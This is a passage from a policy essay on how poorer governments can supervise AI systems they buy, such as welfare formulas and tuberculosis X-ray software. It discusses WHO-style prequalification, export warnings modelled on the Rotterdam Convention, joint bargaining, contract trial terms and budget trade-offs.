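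The World Bank is also replacing its complaints system. In June 2026 it announced that its boards had approved merging the Panel with two other bodies, one of which handles complaints about its private-sector lending. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reported in July that the new body still had no written policy and that campaigners doubted its independence. A guest opinion in Devex, *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, criticizes the Bank's "persistent inability to deliver remedy" when projects cause harm. The policy will help people like the widow most if it provides for compensation as well as findings.

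The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that works as ordinary law with fines, but it protects people in the EU. It covers systems that companies put on the EU market and those whose output is used there. The UN Working Group calls it a double standard that the Act lets companies export systems the EU itself bans. For example, a European company could sell a foreign police force a tool that builds a face-recognition database from pictures taken off the internet, which the Act bans in the EU. A person abroad whom the tool wrongly identified would generally have no breach of the Act to complain about.

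### Informing a buyer and deciding for it

The main objection to all these duties is that outsiders could use them to overrule governments. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* notes that vulnerability often means a reduced capacity to protect oneself, and that anyone who intervenes on that basis has to justify doing so. A funder that decides a ministry can't look after itself may stop listening to it. An outside assessor with a fixed standard of accuracy might have blocked Togo's phone model, even though the government had nothing better ready in time.

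This objection does not apply to most of the duties, because they inform the buyer and leave the decision to it. If a company tells the minister that its system will reject about 300 of every 1,000 eligible households, he can still launch it. If the company refuses to sell because it considers 300 too many, it has made that judgement for him. Similarly, a funder can require a test before launch, so that the government has to find out the error rate, or it can set a maximum error rate and so dictate what the government must do about the result.

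Governments already use this distinction in trade. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a country that bans a hazardous chemical has to notify the importing country before its companies export it, and the importing country can decide whether to accept it. The EU could adopt a similar rule for AI, requiring an exporter to tell a ministry abroad that the EU bans its product and why. The ministry would then decide whether to buy it.

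Information isn't always enough, however. If the minister accepts a high exclusion rate to meet an election date, the widow loses her income. A company that refuses to help him isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting her rather than overriding his choice for his own good.

Sovereignty is the better objection to refusal in such cases. Every welfare policy leaves someone out, and a foreign company has no mandate to correct a government's priorities. This argument carries more weight where citizens can hold their government to account. To do that, they need the provider to give them the same information it gives the minister, including error rates. Refusal is easiest to defend where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse and the people affected can't challenge it, as with face recognition aimed at protesters in a country without independent courts.

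Some campaigners want funders to go further. Human Rights Watch asks the World Bank to stop supporting formulas that rank the poor. It cites an estimate that modest benefits for all children, disabled people and older people in Jordan would cost less than 1% of GDP in the first year and slightly over 2% by 2035. Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank* asks the Bank to pause funding for new ID systems while it reviews the evidence.

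A lender that followed this advice would be deciding for its borrowers, since a government might reasonably prefer to pay fewer families more. The campaigners can reply that the Bank already influences the choice by promoting targeted benefits. That is a good reason for the Bank to present both options with their costs and error rates and to lend for either, but a weaker reason to replace one preferred policy with another.

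### Sellers that leave and governments that plead weakness

A company can avoid all these duties by not selling to poor countries. If it expects to make $60,000 from a small country but testing, translation and support there would cost $80,000, it will stay away. In a country where it expects to make $600,000, it can pay the same costs and still profit. Duties with a fixed cost per country therefore deter sales to small, poor countries most. Careful companies may also leave before careless ones, because only the careful ones would have spent the money.

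This problem depends partly on who pays. If a funder covers $50,000 of local testing, the company's costs fall to $30,000 and the sale is worth making. Other duties cost little, since a company that has written down its product's limits for one buyer can give the same document to the next. Small countries could also share costs by bargaining together. A lost sale can harm or benefit the public, depending on the product. A district without a radiologist may suffer if the maker of X-ray software stays away, but families are better off without a welfare formula that would have wrongly rejected them.

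Leaving after a launch can do more harm, because the agency may have closed its old procedure. The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort and asks companies to consider the harm leaving would cause. For activities that are hard to stop, such as government services, it suggests planning a gradual exit. The invented ministry's supplier could stop the system from issuing new rejections but let it continue processing payments.

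Governments could also use their own weakness as an excuse. If outsiders must make up for whatever a ministry can't do, its minister has less reason to hire auditors and can blame the outsiders after a failure. But one party's duty doesn't cancel another's. The OECD says that companies should not shift their responsibilities onto each other, and the same should apply between companies and governments. If a supplier hid its error rates and a minister ignored months of complaints, both are at fault.

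A ministry's excuse that it could not supervise a system is weaker if it also failed to do things it could have done. The minister could have kept the village committees and moved the launch date without hiring any auditors. Uganda did not need engineers to accept other forms of identification at its grant offices. Disclosure also weakens the excuse, since a minister who has received the error rates in writing can't later claim that nobody told him.

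## How missing supervision could be supplied

Telling a ministry how often a system fails is useful only if someone there can check the figure and act on it. The hypothetical ministry of social affairs would need years to build a testing team. Weak regulators of medicines have a similar problem, and for almost forty years they have relied partly on a shared set of expert checks.

### Prequalification of medicines

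About 70% of countries have regulators too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines properly, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Prequalification of health products* (2026). In 1987 WHO began checking vaccines for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and it later added medicines, diagnostic tests and other products. WHO reviews the manufacturer's evidence and may also test the product and inspect the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list and continues to monitor it. WHO has listed more than 1,700 products.

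Each country still decides what to allow. Under WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the national regulator receives WHO's assessment and inspection findings in confidence and promises a decision within 90 days. A 2022 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, put the usual wait at about two years. The regulator's staff also learn how to do a thorough assessment by reading WHO's files.

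Most international agencies that buy medicines for poor countries require a WHO listing for the kinds of products the programme covers, so manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to apply. Rethink Priorities estimated that the programme cost $30–40 million a year. About half came from Unitaid, a health agency that WHO hosts, a fifth from the Gates Foundation and 30% from manufacturers' fees. But the programme covered only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines, so weak regulators had no such help with the rest.

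### What an AI version could test centrally

WHO has begun to do this for one kind of AI. In June 2025 it approved six programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, after FIND, a non-profit in Geneva, tested them independently, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In 2026 WHO started a pilot to prequalify such software, according to its *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* lists the manufacturer's fees for 2026 as $18,700 for a full assessment plus $4,400 a year, which cover only part of the cost.

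Testing accuracy centrally makes sense because each study needs so many participants. A draft specification from WHO (2024) recommends more than 15,350 people for a screening study where 2% have tuberculosis, since only about 300 of them would be ill. Few clinics could run a study that large for every product. The draft leaves health ministries and programme managers to find out whether the software improves care in their own clinics.

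A central test can't settle where each clinic should set its cut-off. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of one program on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. All three were about equally good at telling ill people from healthy ones, but their scores were distributed differently across the scale. With the cut-off at 40, version 6 would have missed 11 of the 99 cases and version 7 would have missed 33, so a clinic that installed the update and kept its old cut-off would have missed three times as many. One sign of the problem would have been a fall in the share of people sent for a sputum test, from 46% to 10%, which even a ministry with two data staff could monitor.

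WHO's research programme on tropical diseases publishes a method for choosing a cut-off, but it requires a research study that some clinics can't afford. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach used in Manila. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran 641 old X-rays through the software. Radiologists had sent 35% of those patients for a sputum test, and a cut-off of 27 would have sent the same share. The team started at 25 to miss fewer people, then raised the cut-off to 28 after two weeks because the laboratory couldn't keep up.

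Eight months later they raised it again, to 32. Confirmed cases then fell from 4.9% to 4.2% of people screened, either because the software missed more cases or because fewer of the people screened later had tuberculosis. The method is cheap, but it relied on radiologists' past decisions, which a district without a radiologist won't have.

How much a shared body could do depends on the type of system:

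| System | What a shared body could test | What someone must test locally |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis software | How well its scores separate ill people from healthy ones | The cut-off, and whether laboratories can handle the referrals |
| Clinical assistant | Its answers to standard cases in several languages | Whether it recommends drugs the clinic stocks, and how nurses respond |
| Fingerprint matching | False matches in a large database | Failures at the counter, and whether people can use the fallback |
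| Welfare formula | The method, code and documentation | The weights, the register and the exclusion errors |

Welfare formulas would gain least from the list, because each formula's weights come from a single country's survey. It is also unclear who would run the list. The World Bank has the expertise, but it also finances welfare formulas. In health, WHO's draft excludes even tuberculosis software that only assists a radiologist, so an assistant like Penda's AI Consult would need a new category.

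### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that took effect in 2004, requires a government to issue a warning when its exporters ship a banned chemical, and to repeat the warning each year that exports continue.

A second procedure covers chemicals on a shared list. Once governments in at least two regions have reported banning or severely restricting a chemical, an expert committee reviews the evidence and can recommend listing it. A developing country can also propose a pesticide that is causing harm there. If the treaty's members agree to list the chemical, each receives a guidance document and declares whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with these decisions. A country that refuses imports must also stop production at home, so that it can't use the refusal to protect its own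 industry.

Member governments pay for a small secretariat, and each country names an office to handle the notices. The weakness is that a listing needs consensus. The expert committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, but a few countries, including some that mine it, have blocked the listing at every conference since 2006.

An AI treaty that also required consensus would probably fare worse, since the United States and China both export AI and either could veto a listing. Export warnings don't need consensus, so a few willing governments could start with those. The warnings would have to name banned uses rather than particular products, because an AI model, unlike a chemical, can change every few months. The exporter's government would have to handle enforcement, since customs officers can't inspect a service that runs on a foreign server.

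Consent between states also does little for protesters whose own police want to identify them.

### Negotiating together

Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, proposes that governments bargain jointly with large technology companies. He notes that the public documents on Horizon1000, the plan to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, don't explain where the companies will process patients' symptoms, who will keep a model adapted to Rwandan data, or who will pay once the programme ends. Twenty governments could refuse to sign until they had answers, while a single government that refused might lose the offer to its neighbour.

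Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have pooled their vaccine orders since the late 1970s through a fund at the Pan American Health Organization, which negotiates one price for all of them. Each government pays for its own doses plus a small fee.

In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) and Unitaid announced a similar deal for AI, with two makers of tuberculosis software. The annual price per X-ray machine fell from $7,000–12,000 to $2,500–2,850, including installation, training and updates, according to CHAI (2026). Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can use the deal. CHAI and Unitaid used donor money to bargain for these governments, so the governments did not have to bargain together.

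The announcement doesn't mention any duty to tell clinics when an update changes the meaning of a score. One of the two products is CAD4TB, the program in the South African study, so joint negotiators should ask for such a duty as well as a low price.

Joint bargaining fails when members can do better alone. COVAX, the global scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers, India restricted exports, and COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. African governments already compete to attract AI investment, and iAfrica reports a warning that coordination is costly and that governments always have an incentive to negotiate separately.

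Governments have less reason to bargain over price when they are offered free credits, since there is no price to cut at first. A ministry that accepts the credits can still refuse to share its data or act as a reference customer. Groups of governments might therefore achieve more by agreeing on standard contract terms that each could use in its own negotiations.

### Contract terms

A contract should start with a trial in a few districts, and a measured result should decide whether the system expands. Suppose the system may reject no more than 20% of eligible families, and independent interviewers visit a random sample of 500 of those families. A system exactly at the limit would reject about 100 of them, but the number could be higher by chance. If the contract requires a pause at 115 or more, the ministry would wrongly pause such a system about one time in twenty. It would correctly pause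 a system with a true rejection rate of 25% about six times in seven. If the parties don't agree on a number beforehand, the supplier can blame chance for almost any result. Publishing the limit and the result would let courts and journalists check whether the ministry enforced the limit.

The paper procedure should stay open during the trial and afterwards, with enough staff to keep payments going if the ministry has to enforce a pause.

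The ministry also needs to be able to leave its supplier. Wilton Park recommends exit plans and clear rights over data. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) adds open interfaces, a handover of maintenance and training for local engineers. A presentation published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, suggests requiring suppliers to disclose, before a contract is awarded, how long moving the full dataset elsewhere would take and how much it would cost. The ministry should test this during the trial by loading its exported records into another program, so that it finds out whether the files are usable before it commits to the supplier.

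Small governments may struggle to enforce a contract against a foreign company, so holding back part of the fee until the system passes its test is more practical than suing abroad. Some events are beyond a supplier's control, as when the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026. The Asset's commentary *Time for governments to work towards digital sovereignty* calls a contract that can't be enforced against another country's laws "optimism". A paper procedure would at least keep payments going if access were lost.

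### A $10 million budget

Suppose a lender gives a ministry $10 million to replace village committees with a system that decides which households receive a benefit. The ministry must register 600,000 households at $10 each, and half of them qualify. It can spend everything on the launch or hold back $2.4 million for supervision.

| Item | All spent on launch | Money held back |
|---|---|---|
| Software, computers and training | $4.0m | $4.0m |
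| Testing before and after launch | None | $0.6m |
| Appeals and paper applications | None | $1.2m |
| Moving data and changing supplier | None | $0.6m |
| Registering households | $6.0m | $3.6m |
| Households registered | 600,000 | 360,000 |

The slower plan registers 240,000 fewer households, a reduction of 40%. This gives both the minister and the lender less success to report, so money for testing and appeals is easy to cut when a project runs over budget. The lender could prevent such cuts by keeping the $2.4 million in a separate account.

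The effect on families depends on what they had before. Suppose the committees miss 30% of those who qualify and the untested system misses 25%, while testing and appeals together cut that to 10%. If all 600,000 households move to the untested system, it misses 75,000 of the 300,000 families who qualify. Under the slower plan, the tested system covers 180,000 qualifying families and misses 18,000 of them. The committees, still funded from the ministry's ordinary budget, cover the other 120,000 and miss 36,000. The slower plan is better because it misses 54,000 in total.

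The result reverses if the country had no benefit before. The slower plan then leaves 138,000 families with nothing (all 120,000 qualifying families in the unregistered areas and the 18,000 the system misses), compared with 75,000 under the faster launch. Registering everyone while keeping the safeguards would cost $12.4 million. A lender that wants both speed and supervision has to pay the extra 24% or accept that its choice leaves some families waiting.

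### Outside help by late 2026

Government AI safety institutes have the testing skills that weak ministries lack. Kenya belongs to their international network and in 2025 took part in a joint test of language models in ten languages, including Swahili. Such testing could help a clinic choose a chatbot. But much of the institutes' work concerns dangers from frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks, and checking another country's welfare formula is a very different task. Britain's institute gives away its testing software, but the ministry's two data staff would still have to learn it and write their own test cases.

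In July 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on building countries' AI capacity. In August 2025, it agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses research, so a ministry can't send it a product to test.

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, conclude that cooperation among developing countries still consists mostly of declarations and working groups, and has not yet produced joint purchasing, funding arrangements or mutual recognition of standards. They propose that neighbouring countries accept each other's trial results in areas such as health and digital identity. They also want at least three trained AI regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years. Three people could not test every system a government buys, but they could read a shared assessment and organise a local check.

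Regional regulators could eventually employ larger teams. The African Medicines Agency, whose founding treaty took effect in 2021, is an obvious candidate to supervise medical software, though not welfare or identity systems. The voluntary reviews that Eticas carried out with Germany's development agency were closer to what the hypothetical ministry needs.

### Borrowed supervision as a new dependence

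A ministry that relies on an outside tester also depends on that tester's funding. WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) says that 35 experienced staff left in 2025, a year of large aid cuts. GHTC's *WHO in transition* warns that smaller teams could make manufacturers wait longer for prequalification. AI would make this problem worse because an approval for software may mean little after the next update, whereas an approved medicine stays the same.

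Funders of a testing body can also have an interest in its findings. According to Swissinfo, the Gates Foundation has become WHO's largest single funder because of US cuts. The foundation also pays for AI assistants in African clinics, so if WHO began to assess such assistants, it might have to judge products that the foundation supports. Publishing the test methods and results would make favouritism easier to spot, and a second testing body would give governments another source of assessments.

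A ministry without an outside tester already depends on the supplier's own claims, which weakens the objection. Prequalification has also helped poorer countries build their own skills. Manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries now make over 40% of the medicines on WHO's list, and WHO plans in the long term to hand more of the prequalification work to national and regional regulators. An AI version could develop the same way if local staff joined each assessment and took over more of it every year. Cai and Guan warn that projects which supply only software, equipment or short courses can end with a government as dependent as before.

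An outside body can run tests, but it can't make a government act on the results. Kenya's health authority launched its premium formula on schedule despite IDinsight's warnings. More testers would not have changed that, but a lender or a court with the power to delay the launch might have.
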